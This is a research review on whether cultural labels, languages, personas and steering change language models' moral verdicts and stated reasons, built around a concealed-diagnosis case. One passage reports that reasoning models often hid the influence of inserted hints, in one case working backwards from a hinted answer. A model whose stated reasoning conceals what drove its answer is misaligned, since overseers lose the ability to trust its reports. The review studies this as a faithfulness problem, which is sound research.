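Naming a culture usually changes a model's answers, but often by less than people's answers differ across cultures, and sometimes in the wrong direction. The evidence comes from studies of value surveys, personal advice, image ratings and emergencies. None of these studies involved judging a lie or deciding whether a patient should hear a diagnosis, so applying them to the scarf and grandmother cases is an inference from related tasks.

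A researcher who wanted a Chinese verdict on the grandmother could change the prompt in four ways. They could add a country label, such as "I am from China", or ask the whole question in Chinese. They could give the model a persona, such as a retired teacher in Nanjing. They could also include worked examples showing how people in China judged other cases.

Studies often change several things at once, such as the prompt's language and the culture it names, which makes it hard to tell what effect each has. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) separates these two. It asks the same survey questions in English and Simplified Chinese, and in each language it adds an American cultural prompt, a Chinese one or none. If only the language mattered, the three Chinese-language versions would produce similar answers.

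### Cultural prompting on value surveys

Tao and colleagues (2024) made an early case for cultural prompting. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) cites their work as showing that prompts could move commercial models closer to a target culture, and that models tend to keep Western values even when told to take another perspective.

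*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested cultural prompting on eight models and six countries. It used a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede that scores national cultures on six dimensions, including individualism. The table gives the distance between the models' scores and each country's, added up over all models and dimensions.

| Country | Without a cultural prompt | With a cultural prompt |
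|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,028 | 892 |
| India | 1,276 | 991 |
| Japan | 1,675 | 1,355 |
| China | 1,677 | 1,388 |
| Iran | 1,129 | 1,169 |
| France | 1,310 | 1,489 |

When the prompt named a culture, the models' total distance from the human scores across all six countries fell by only 10%. It rose for both France and Iran, so the failures were not confined to non-Western countries. DeepSeek-V3.1's distance fell from 1,037 to 792, but Llama 3.1, the closest of the eight models without a cultural prompt, moved farther away, from 699 to 962. GPT-5 improved from 1,174 to 1,006 but was still farther from the human scores than GPT-4 was without a cultural prompt (710).

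### Advice for users in ten countries

People ask chatbots for advice but seldom give them values questionnaires. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, an April 2026 audit, used ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, the user's family has chosen a spouse the user feels nothing for. In another, the eldest child has a job offer abroad while the parents need care. In a third, the user discovers that a relative is seriously harming people.

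Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each dilemma for users in ten countries. For nine of the countries, the prompts came in three versions: the local language without a label, the local language with a label such as "I am from India", and English with the label. The United States prompts came only in English without a label. Each model answered each prompt once, for a total of 840 responses.

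Two other models then scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The audit compared these scores with answers to the World Values Survey, rescaled to the same range. On average the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was about 0.9 for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 0.46 for Gemini. By country, the gap was largest for Nigeria (1.85), followed by Russia and China at about 1.2 each. For the United States, the advice was also about 0.65 points more individualist than Americans' survey answers.

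The next table compares the survey averages for six of the countries with the scores for each version of the prompt. Nigeria's local-language prompts were in English.

| Country | Survey | Local language, no label | Local language, label | English, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| India | 2.22 | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 2.50 | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Germany | 3.51 | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
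| Mexico | 3.52 | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 4.11 | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |

Adding a label to the local-language prompt lowered the nine-country average from 3.94 to 3.74. For Mexico, the label made the advice match the survey average. For Nigeria, it closed about a fifth of the gap. For Japan, it moved the advice away from the survey average, because the models treated Japanese users as more group-oriented than Japanese respondents say they are. The audit attributes this to old stereotypes of Japan in the training text.

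Whether the models track human differences depends on the countries compared. With labeled English prompts, the ratio of model change to human change is 1.05 between India and Germany, which is almost perfect. Between Nigeria and Japan it is −0.14, meaning the models' scores move in the opposite direction from people's. Across all ten countries, each model's scores correlated positively but not significantly with the survey.

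The effect of language was smaller and differed by model. With the label in place, Claude's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. Correcting for the three tests makes Claude's result borderline and Gemini's no longer significant. The audit relied on machine translation, which may have changed the tone of the dilemmas.

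The size of the gap from local values is uncertain, partly because the two scoring models agreed only moderately (r = 0.575). The survey questions also match the dilemmas only loosely. For example, attitudes to divorce are used for the dilemma about an arranged marriage, and the importance of religion is used for the one about seeing a therapist despite the family's objections.

The rescaling is also a problem. China scores exactly 1.00 on attitudes to authority and Mexico exactly 5.00. The audit describes these as the ends of the survey's own answer scale, but a country's average could only reach either end if every respondent had chosen the same extreme answer. The rescaling more likely stretched the differences between countries. Japan scores 5.00 on the questions used for four of the ten dilemmas, and since no advice can score above 5, the models could not have been too individualist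 for Japan on those four. Part of the Japanese reversal may therefore result from the rescaling.

The label's effect on the advice does not depend on the survey values. The audit compared labelled English prompts with the unlabelled American ones and reports large label effects, from 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations. However, the scoring models knew which country each user came from, so they may have judged similar advice differently for an American and an Indian. One comparison suggests that this had little effect. Nigeria's unlabelled prompts should have been identical to the American ones, and the advice scored 4.17 for Nigeria and 4.23 for the United States.

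In the medical dilemma, the user doubts a treatment that a doctor has prescribed, and the family says that questioning doctors is inappropriate. The advice was more individualist than the survey on this dilemma and seven others. The strongest individualist lean (1.85) was on whether a woman should keep her career after marriage. When the user wanted to challenge a manager, however, the models were slightly more deferential than the survey (−0.26), so their advice about the grandmother might depend on whether they treat her case as a family matter or a professional one.

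### Robots deciding whom to help first

Because advice is open-ended, the April audit needed other models to score it. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) instead asked models to choose between two options. They told the models to act as a robot deciding whom to help first, for example five failing students or two, a distressed child or a distressed grandparent, or a chief executive or a homeless patient.

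Ng and Kasneci used the Moral Machine experiment as their human baseline. In that experiment, about 2.3 million people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Choosing whom to help first is less serious than choosing whose life to save, so they did not expect the percentages to match. They checked only whether the models ranked the countries in the same order as people did.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite answered nine scenarios for the United States in English, China in Chinese, Japan in Japanese and Mexico in Spanish. Each answered 100 times under each of four kinds of prompt, which gave 57,600 decisions. For every pair of countries, the researchers checked whether the model chose an option more often in the country whose people favour it more strongly. If *C* pairs are in the right order, *D* are reversed and *T* are tied, then

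τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D* + *T*).

A τ of 1 means every pair is in the right order, and 0 means there are as many reversed pairs as right ones. Across all decisions, τ was 0.086, and it depended heavily on the prompt.

| Prompt | τ |
|---|---|
| Local language only | 0.05 |
| Adds the country where the robot works | 0.05 |
| Also asks for step-by-step reasoning | −0.08 |
| Also gives contrasting local examples | 0.32 |

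Naming the country made no difference on average, but it made GPT-4o worse. Asking for reasoning reduced the share of cases in which all 100 answers were the same from 59% to 27%, but the added variation often put the countries in the wrong order.

The examples helped most, although they nearly gave away the answer. They described people in the country as tending to favour one side, though the other might come first in some cases. The share of results that followed the human order rose from 31% to 81% for choices about social status and from 33% to 63% for choices about age, but fell from 46% to 25% for choices between many people and few. GPT-4o's τ did not improve, although more of its results followed the human order. Ng and Kasneci suggest that prompting may have less influence where a model has a strong default. In nearly half the cases about numbers of people, the models gave the same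 result for all four countries.

They also report that the models did better in Western languages. About 31% of results in English and 32% in Spanish followed the human order and favoured the same side as people did, compared with 19% in Chinese and 17% in Japanese. Western languages have no consistent advantage if one counts every result that followed the human order, whichever side it favoured. The shares are then 39% for English, 40% for Spanish, 37% for Chinese and 44% for Japanese. In Chinese and Japanese, the models often shifted towards the weaker local preference but went too far and favoured the opposite side. Because each country had its own language, the study cannot separate the effect of language from that of country.

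### Personas that overshoot or fall short

Personas may often shift a model's judgments too far. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which personas shifted models' moral decisions substantially more than the same traits shift people's, above all for political personas. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) studies such personas, built from age, gender, culture, religion, politics, income and education.

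In Los Angeles, support for telling a patient about their cancer was 27 points lower among Korean Americans aged 81 or over than among younger ones. If a model's support dropped by 60 points when it played an 85-year-old Korean American, the change would be in the right direction but would exaggerate the difference.

A wide spread of answers does not by itself show overshoot. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, generated 93,312 personas whose values ranged much more widely than the averages of real countries. But individuals always vary more than national averages do, and the researchers created a persona for every possible combination of ten traits, including combinations that are rare in real life.

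Dao-Sy and colleagues compared several kinds of prompt by giving crash dilemmas to Phi-4, a mid-sized open model, and measuring how far its choices were from those of people in each of 20 countries.

| Method | Average distance from people's choices |
|---|---|
| No cultural prompt | 0.454 |
| A paragraph describing the country's values | 0.452 |
| Six personas combined | 0.364 |
| The researchers' own method | 0.346 |

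The method uses a young, a middle-aged and an older persona for each country, plus one for the country as a whole. It combines the personas' preferences and gradually pulls each decision towards the average of earlier decisions for that country.

The personas appear to work much better than a description of the country, but most of the gain may have little to do with culture. When the researchers gave two other models the profile of a random or very distant country, the results were only slightly worse. The smaller model's distance from people's choices increased by at most 0.003, whereas the whole method had reduced it by about 0.09. The larger model's distance increased by about 0.02. The researchers note that less extreme decisions score better on their measure. Averaging several personas can make a model's choices more moderate, and so closer to people's almost everywhere, even if the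 model has no information about the country.

Telling a model to answer as a person from a given culture can also leave a gap between its ratings and those of people from that culture. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' ratings of images of food, clothing and buildings from the United States and China with those of five American and five Chinese raters. For the Chinese images, it placed each model's ratings on a scale from −1 (the Chinese raters' view) to 1 (the American raters' view). When told to answer as an American, the models averaged −0.20, closer to the Chinese raters' view, and only one of the six scored above 0.

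The models' remaining lean was towards the Chinese raters rather than the American ones. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that the models rarely gave low ratings, which brought them closer to whichever group rated more generously. The researchers chose many of the images because the two groups disagreed about them, so the lean could change direction with a different set.

Examples widened the gap in this study. After the models saw five images with human ratings, their average under the American persona moved back to between −0.30 and −0.37. The result was nearly the same whether Americans or Chinese had supplied the ratings. The robot audit's examples may have worked better because they described the local tendency in words, while these gave the models only a few numbers to infer it from.

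### Steering inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can try to change its values without relying on the prompt. Dang and colleagues did this with three small open models, aiming at Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. They wrote scenarios with two possible choices, one more traditional and one more secular, for example. They recorded the model's activations for each choice and averaged the differences to get a direction, **v**. They then added some of that direction while the model processed a new scenario:

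**h**′ = **h** + α**v**,

where **h** is the original activation and α sets how strongly, and which way, to push.

Combining steering with a prompt brought the models closer to the four countries' survey positions than either did alone. But the researchers chose α to minimize the distance to each target country on a separate set of scenarios, so the method used information about the country that a simple label does not provide.

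Steering was also imprecise. Dang and colleagues used two dimensions, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security to self-expression. When they moved a model one unit along the intended dimension, it also moved between 0.72 and 0.81 units along the other. Adding a prompt reduced this side effect to between 0.53 and 0.74 units. The two dimensions are correlated in human survey data too, so some of the side effect may be realistic. Even so, a developer who wanted to change only a model's view of family authority would probably change other views as well. Steering was especially likely to overshoot the target in legal scenarios.

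Steering worked less well in Dao-Sy and colleagues' crash dilemmas, where it reduced Phi-4's distance only to 0.430, while the combined personas reduced it to 0.364. The two studies' results also differ for descriptions of a country's values. Such a description barely affected Phi-4, but Dang and colleagues found that it consistently worked better than "You are a person living in" the country. Neither prompt helped Llama significantly, however.

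The choice of test may explain the disagreement. Dang and colleagues based both their descriptions and scenarios on the World Values Survey, so a description that mentioned people's attitude to religion could precede a scenario about religious holidays. The survey contains no comparable questions about whom a car should spare.

### Predictions for the scarf and the grandmother

Naming a culture in the prompt would probably make a model more willing to follow the wishes of the grandmother's family, but the shift would probably be smaller than the difference in opinion between cultural groups. If "we are a Korean family" lowered a model's support for telling the patient by 10 points, the shift would be in the right direction but only a quarter of the 40-point gap between Korean and European Americans in Los Angeles.

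The Japanese result suggests a different risk, that a label will bring up an outdated or one-sided idea of the culture. A model that associated China with protective families could favour concealment, although most of the Chinese cancer patients surveyed wanted to know their diagnosis. Researchers should also vary which person the label describes, because the speaker of "I am from China" could be the doctor, the son or the grandmother.

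The language of the prompt may matter more in medicine than it did in the April audit. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* found that when prompted in English rather than Chinese, models rated the same case of depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Studies of people had found a similar pattern. A son who asked about his mother in Chinese might therefore get different advice than a doctor would who asked about her in English. However, depression differs from cancer in many ways, and the effects of naming a culture in that study seemed to depend on the model.

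Stating the custom outright would probably change the verdict most. The prompt could say that families in the area usually hear the news first, though some patients ask to be told directly. If the model then advised speaking to the family, it would be using information from the prompt. That advice would be useful to a doctor, but it wouldn't show what the model had learned about the culture.

In the scarf example, a cultural label should hardly affect whether the model calls the compliment a lie, because the American and Chinese average ratings for the dinner guest differed by only 0.28 points. If a model's rating fell from 4.7 to 3.0 when the prompt described the guest as Chinese, the drop would be about six times the human difference, and a model that ignored the label would be closer to the human pattern.

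It is harder to predict whether models will judge the compliment acceptable. If honesty training has given a model a firm default against false statements, labels and examples may have as little effect as they did on the choice between many people and few. A description based on the World Values Survey would probably not help either, since the survey has no questions about white lies. And if models avoid giving low ratings, as they did with the images, their ratings could make white lies look acceptable in every country.

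A researcher could test for such a default by adding the Korean label to two versions of the grandmother's case, one in which the doctor says nothing about the diagnosis and one in which he says "it is only an ulcer". If the model follows local custom except where it conflicts with a firm rule against falsehood, the label should make its verdict on the silence more lenient and have little effect on its verdict on the false statement. The researcher would need to record the verdict separately from the stated rationale, because respect for the family might appear in the rationale without changing the verdict. The researcher would also need to test several wordings of each version, since rewording alone can change a verdict.

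## Do the verdict and the stated reasons change together?

The verdict and the stated reasons don't always change together. When researchers change the language of a moral question, models often give different verdicts for broadly similar reasons. There is less evidence of models keeping a verdict and adapting only their reasons, because the best-known study of this fixed the verdict in advance. Nobody seems to have recorded both the verdict and the reasons for a white lie or a concealed diagnosis, so any prediction about the grandmother is inferred from other moral questions.

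### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a researcher gives a model the grandmother's case twice, once without mentioning a culture and once with the sentence "The family is Chinese". Each time, the model gives a verdict and a rationale.

| What changes | Example | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Both | "Tell her, because she has a right to know" becomes "Keep silent, because her children should carry this for her" | The label brought in new considerations, or the model wrote new reasons to fit a new verdict |
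| Neither | "Tell her, because she has a right to know" both times | The model ignored the label, or has a default that the label cannot shift |
| Only the verdict | "Tell her, because that is best for her" becomes "Keep silent, because that is best for her" | The model applied one principle to different assumptions about the facts, or something it did not write down moved the verdict |
| Only the reasons | "Tell her, because she has a right to know" becomes "Tell her, because honesty keeps a family close" | The model adapted its wording to the culture but not its advice |

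If only the stated reasons change, they could mislead a user. A son in Nanjing who reads about keeping the family close may think the advice is specific to China, when a son in Ohio would get the same advice with different reasons. But such a change isn't necessarily a fault. A Chinese doctor who thinks patients should know their diagnosis would also look for reasons that the relatives could accept.

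The result also depends on how finely the researcher sorts the reasons. "She will be able to say goodbye" and "the shock would take away her hope" both appeal to the grandmother's welfare, so a researcher who puts them in one category will find that only the verdict changed. If they are in separate categories, the researcher will find that the reason changed too.

### Different verdicts, similar reasons

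In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025, revised 2026), Farid, Lin and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models had 2 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Their questions came from four datasets. MoralExceptQA (148 cases of rule-breaking) and the much larger ETHICS have English scenarios and judgments, and CMoralEval has Chinese ones. The researchers machine-translated all three into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, needed no translation because speakers of each language had supplied its scenarios and judgments. They used 194 UniMoral dilemmas per language.

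Each model was asked, in the language of the question, to reason step by step and then give a verdict, usually on whether an action was permissible. The models often gave different verdicts on the same scenario in different languages. On questions originally in English, their English verdicts differed from their Spanish ones 18% of the time, from their Russian ones 20% of the time and from their Chinese ones 21% of the time.

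Farid and colleagues studied the explanations written by Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best average score. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated how much each explanation drew on each of ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges an act by its effect on overall well-being, received the most weight in five of the six languages, with 38% to 56% of the total. In Hindi, deontology, which judges an act by duties and rules, received the most, with 38%. The explanations also followed similar steps in every language. They usually identified the problem and applied an ethical theory, and hardly ever suggested that anyone seek advice.

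In this pattern, the model changes its verdict but keeps its stated reasons. If that happened in the grandmother's case, a model might favour telling her when prompted in English and staying silent when prompted in Arabic, and justify both by what would do the most good.

However, the study changed only the language of the prompt. Its prompts never instructed a model to answer as a member of a culture, and an Arabic question doesn't indicate whether the family lives in Cairo or Paris. Some of the differences in verdicts may also have little to do with morality. The next table shows how well the models' verdicts matched the reference answers, measured by weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1.

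| Language | All 13 models, UniMoral | Qwen3.5-27B, ETHICS questions on duty | Qwen3.5-27B, ETHICS questions on justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Spanish | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.93 |

Qwen scored 0.13 on duty in Hindi, far below the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. A fault in the prompt, the translation or the processing of answers seems more likely than a different view of duty, especially since the same model scored 0.93 on justice in Hindi. In one example printed by Farid and colleagues, the model's Hindi answer contained no verdict that their program could read. Hindi is also the only language in which the reasons looked different, so that difference may be unreliable too.

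Weaker language skill probably explains another part of the gap. Among the Qwen models, larger versions did much better than smaller ones in Arabic and Hindi, but the gain in English was smaller. We would expect this if the small models had trouble understanding the questions. But larger Gemma models did not improve in the same way. The UniMoral scores are also hard to compare across languages, because each language has its own scenarios and some sets may be harder.

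The similarity of the reasons is also uncertain, because the evidence for it comes from one model's explanations and another model's ratings of them. An expert checked 40 explanations, all in English or Hindi, and mostly agreed with the ratings. Nobody checked the Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish explanations, which supply most of the evidence that the reasons are alike.

Some prompts also named the theory to use. One Hindi prompt described the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics, and a Chinese one defined deontology as concerned with duties and rules. A model that follows such instructions will give similar reasons in every language, even if its reasons would have differed without them.

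There is no human baseline for the reasons either. People's explanations might look just as similar if someone sorted them into ten theories. The readers' morals in Wu and Piper's study, for example, hardly differed by language.

One printed example shows how much detail the broad categories can leave out. Someone has stopped exercising because their trainer is taking a break after overworking herself, and the model has to decide whether this is a reasonable explanation. It answered yes in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, and no in Arabic. Its reason in Arabic was that the trainer could no longer train effectively. In Russian, it also suggested that she was inefficient, but concluded that the explanation was reasonable. In Spanish, it accepted the explanation because the reason was objective and external to the person. The model therefore gave similar reasons for opposite verdicts in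 Arabic and Russian, and different reasons for the same verdict in Russian and Spanish.

Farid and colleagues also asked whether the verdicts followed local values. UniMoral records the moral values of the people who judged its dilemmas, such as how much weight they give to care or authority. None of these values significantly predicted the models' choices in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi, and care was not a significant predictor in any language. With 194 dilemmas per language, the researchers could easily have missed modest effects, but they found no evidence that the verdicts changed because the models had adapted to local values.

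Finally, the researchers searched the training text of another model, OLMo-2, for phrases that appeared in its answers. Only about 3% of the English text matched word for word, and the matching documents were mostly in the language of the answer. They conclude that similar reasoning can arise from different training text. But they measured the similarity in Qwen, so they have not shown similar reasoning arising from different training text within one model.

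### Can the reasons change alone?

The classic evidence that models adapt their reasons to an audience concerns American politics. In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons (2022) gave 3,000 short scenarios to versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Meta's OPT. Each prompt stated a liberal or conservative identity and whether the action was moral or immoral. The model then had to justify that judgment.

Simmons counted words linked to five moral concerns in models' responses to liberal and conservative prompts. Earlier research had found that American liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives also appeal to loyalty, authority and sanctity. The models' vocabulary generally shifted the same way. Across four models, five concerns and three dictionaries, only 11 of the 60 comparisons went against the expected direction, and all 11 differences were below one percentage point. The effect tended to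 be stronger in larger models.

These models could write different reasons for the same verdict. But the prompt supplied the verdict, so the study doesn't show what they would have done if they had been free to choose one.

Later work suggests that the verdict would sometimes have changed too. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that replacing one contested political term with another reversed the model's position in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed models. When the prompt described the user, stated political ideology predicted the model's position better than race, gender, age or education. A prompt about values can also change what a model chooses as well as the words it uses. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), models told to prioritize avoiding harm donated 39% less than models told to prioritize loyalty.

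Recent work on culture-aware reasoning addresses the question about cultures more directly but does not isolate a change in reasons. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 moral considerations and methods of reasoning, which it calls grounds. A model first selects the grounds that suit the situation and the culture, then reasons from them in the user's language. For one situation, the English selection included reasoning from first principles, while the Korean one included contractarianism, the idea that moral rules rest on agreement. The researchers link the Korean choice to Confucian values.

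The selected grounds did not always appear in the reasoning. In one English example, a fire chief had let his crew take wood from felled trees. The model had to decide whether someone who valued both public ethics and forgiveness would accept punishing him. It selected ten grounds but explicitly mentioned only two, both in favour of upholding standards. It answered yes, although the reference answer was "ambiguous".

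Selecting culturally suitable grounds also didn't reliably improve the verdicts. The method raised one small model's average score across three benchmarks from 55.3 to 56.1 out of 100, but lowered the other two models' averages from 55.2 to 54.8 and from 54.1 to 50.6. Scores improved for all three only after the researchers trained the models on reasoning that had led to correct answers. These averages don't show how many individual verdicts changed, since gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

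Models may also give much the same high-minded reasons whatever the dilemma. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six dilemmas, including one about whether a doctor should tell the truth. They sorted the answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) to universal principles (stage 6). Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% for people. The average stage was 5.32 for the doctor dilemma and between 5.28 and 5.61 for the other five. Asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

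Kasat and colleagues did not vary culture, but their results show how a researcher could miss a change in reasons. Appeals to the grandmother's dignity and to what free and equal relatives would agree to could both count as stage 5 or 6. If a Chinese label led a model to switch from one appeal to the other, the stage would hardly change.

The study also reports that in some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, high-stage reasons accompanied choices more typical of lower stages. It is unclear how a choice alone can reveal a stage, since a doctor might keep silent to obey the family or because the patient once said she would rather not know. Also, other models did the scoring, and they may have rated talk of rights and principles too highly.

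### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

A rationale is faithful if it describes what produced the verdict. To test this, researchers change a prompt in a way they know will affect the answer, then check whether the change appears in the rationale. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes early experiments by Turpin and colleagues, who suggested a wrong answer or rearranged the options in a multiple-choice question. The answers changed, but the reason for the change never appeared in the stated reasoning.

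*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports similar results for reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working before they answer. When researchers inserted an answer into the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. One trigonometry prompt hinted that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internal workings found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value that would lead to 4.

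Rates of acknowledgment vary greatly between tests. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a hint 95.5% of the time in its working and 72.5% in its answer to the user. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 99.3% and 79.9%. The reasons Farid and colleagues analysed came from the same Qwen model, which is somewhat reassuring, but they were explanations in its answers, where acknowledgment was less common. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes the research as showing that reasoning models are more faithful than others but far from perfect.

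A cultural label resembles a hint in some ways. If adding "The family is Chinese" changes the verdict, the label had an effect even if the rationale doesn't mention it. A model can also write a paragraph about Chinese families and still give the verdict it would have given without the label. To learn whether the label mattered, researchers therefore have to compare answers with and without it, because reading the rationales isn't enough.

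Rationales can also be true but incomplete. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by changing details of the prompt, and finds reasoning that omits important parts of the decision. In the grandmother's case, "she has a right to know" might have influenced the verdict, but so might her age, which the rationale never mentions.

Whether the model writes its reasons before or after the verdict also matters. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 versions of a dilemma about whom a self-driving car should save. Some prompts asked for the reasons first and others for the verdict first. The researchers scored the reasons from −1 (entirely rules and duties) to 1 (entirely consequences).

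| | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Lean towards consequences | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Score for saving the larger group | 0.792 | 0.641 |

The order therefore affected both the reasons and the decisions. Reasons the models gave before deciding were also more closely related to their decisions. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model may give reasons afterwards because it is expected to explain itself.

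This complicates the findings on language, because some of the utilitarian reasoning in *One Model, Many Morals* may have appeared only after the model had decided. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, then a decision, then a short explanation, and the researchers analysed both pieces of reasoning together. Samway and colleagues used only English prompts, so it is unclear whether the order has the same effect in other languages.

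### A worked test on the grandmother's case

A researcher could separate the four outcomes by running two prompts 100 times each. Both prompts describe the grandmother's cancer and her children's request for silence, but only one says that the family is Chinese. The model must answer "tell her" or "keep silent" and explain why. The researcher records the verdict and whether the stated reasons mention a family's duty to protect or care for her. These invented figures show four possible results.

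| Model | "Tell her", no label | "Tell her", label | Family duty mentioned, no label | Family duty mentioned, label | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 80% | 50% | 26% | 70% | Both |
| T | 80% | 78% | 26% | 28% | Neither |
| U | 80% | 50% | 26% | 27% | Only the verdict |
| V | 80% | 79% | 26% | 70% | Only the reasons |

Running each prompt once would not be enough. If *p* is the share of "tell her" verdicts without the label, two runs of that prompt will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For all four models this is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If *q* is the share with the label, a run without the label and a run with it will disagree with probability

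*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

For Model V this probability is 33%, so its verdict would often flip when the researcher added the label, even though the label had almost no effect. For Model S, the probability is 50%. Two runs of Model S on the same prompt disagree 32% of the time without the label and 50% with it, an average of 41%, so the label adds 9 points. The extra disagreement is always (*p* − *q*)², and here *p* and *q* differ by 0.3. Even a large change in a model's verdicts adds fairly little to the flip rate, so the researcher should also report the change in the shares.

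The mentions of family duty need a similar correction. Suppose that without the label, Model S mentions duty in 10% of its rationales for telling and 90% of those for silence, which gives the overall figure of 26%. If the label changed only how often the model chose each verdict, an even split between telling and silence would raise the figure to 50%. The remaining rise, from 50% to 70%, would show that the label had also changed the reasons Model S gave for the same verdict.

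Model U's reasons would need a closer look. It favours silence in half its answers with the label and a fifth without it, but mentions family duty about equally often in both. The answers with the label may also cite the loss of hope the news would cause the grandmother, a reason the researcher did not count. The researcher should therefore also record appeals to her welfare, her right to know and the wrongness of lying before concluding that the reasons stayed the same.

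A rationale can mention a reason without endorsing it. Model V might write, "Her children feel a duty to protect her, but she has a right to know," which mentions family duty only to set it aside. The researcher should record which side each reason supports. The people sorting the rationales should not know which prompt produced them, so the researcher would have to remove references to China first.

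*The Culture Within* (2026) offers a useful scoring procedure, in which the judge first identifies a response's main recommendation and compares it with a description of the local norm. The judge treats the values in the rationale as secondary evidence and does not penalize a response for omitting them. This test needs separate scores for the verdict and the reasons, but the procedure gives a single label. A response with the locally supported verdict can drop from "aligned" to "partially aligned" because its reasons conflict with local values, so a change in the reasons alone could look like a change in the advice.

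Even if Model S gave the results in the table, they would not prove that family duty caused it to favour silence. To test this, the researcher could write another pair of prompts in which the grandmother's old friend, rather than her children, asks for silence. The label's effect should shrink if family duty explains it. If the label still lowers support for telling her by 30 points, family duty is a poor explanation, no matter how many rationales mention it.

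The researcher should also collect verdicts without reasons, and vary whether the reasons come before or after the verdict. If the label changed the verdict only when the model reasoned first, the written reasoning would probably be part of the cause. If the label had the same effect when the model wrote no reasons, the model would not need written reasons to reach its verdict. Asking for more reasoning might not make the verdicts steadier, since *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that explicit deliberation improved stability only to a limited extent.

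## How much can a probe of this kind show?

A probe shows how a model answers one set of cases, asked in one way. Researchers can conclude from it that the model judges lies by Western standards only if the probe is reliable and valid. It is reliable if the result stays much the same when they repeat it or change details that shouldn't matter, and valid if it measures the standard they intended to measure. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews psychological tests of models and reports mixed evidence on reliability. For example, models were generally more consistent on personality questionnaires than on political ones. Nobody seems to have checked the reliability of a probe about white lies or concealed diagnoses, so the evidence comes from related tests.

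### Verdicts that change with the format

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options or had the models reply with a number instead of words, neither of which changes what the question means. On a scale from 0 to 1, the differences between countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, and the changes of format often shifted a model's answers by more than that. Listing "completely acceptable" first instead of last might therefore change which country's answers are closest to the model's.

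How a case is told matters too. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They had one model rewrite the disputes without changing the underlying conflict. Four other models then decided whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault.

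| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different location or one sentence fewer | 7.5% |
| An added remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Retelling in the first or third person, without the forum's language | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to a separate system message | 22.5% |
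| Giving the dispute alone, with no instructions or list of verdicts | 55.0% |

Depending on the model, between 4% and 13% of verdicts changed even when the prompt stayed the same, so the small edits may have had no effect. The retellings clearly had one, but most of it seems to come from dropping the forum's style and the question that goes with it. The original posts were already in the first person, and retelling them in the first person still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third person. In the gift case, whether the case reads like a forum post or an exam question might matter more than whether the guest is "I" or "she".

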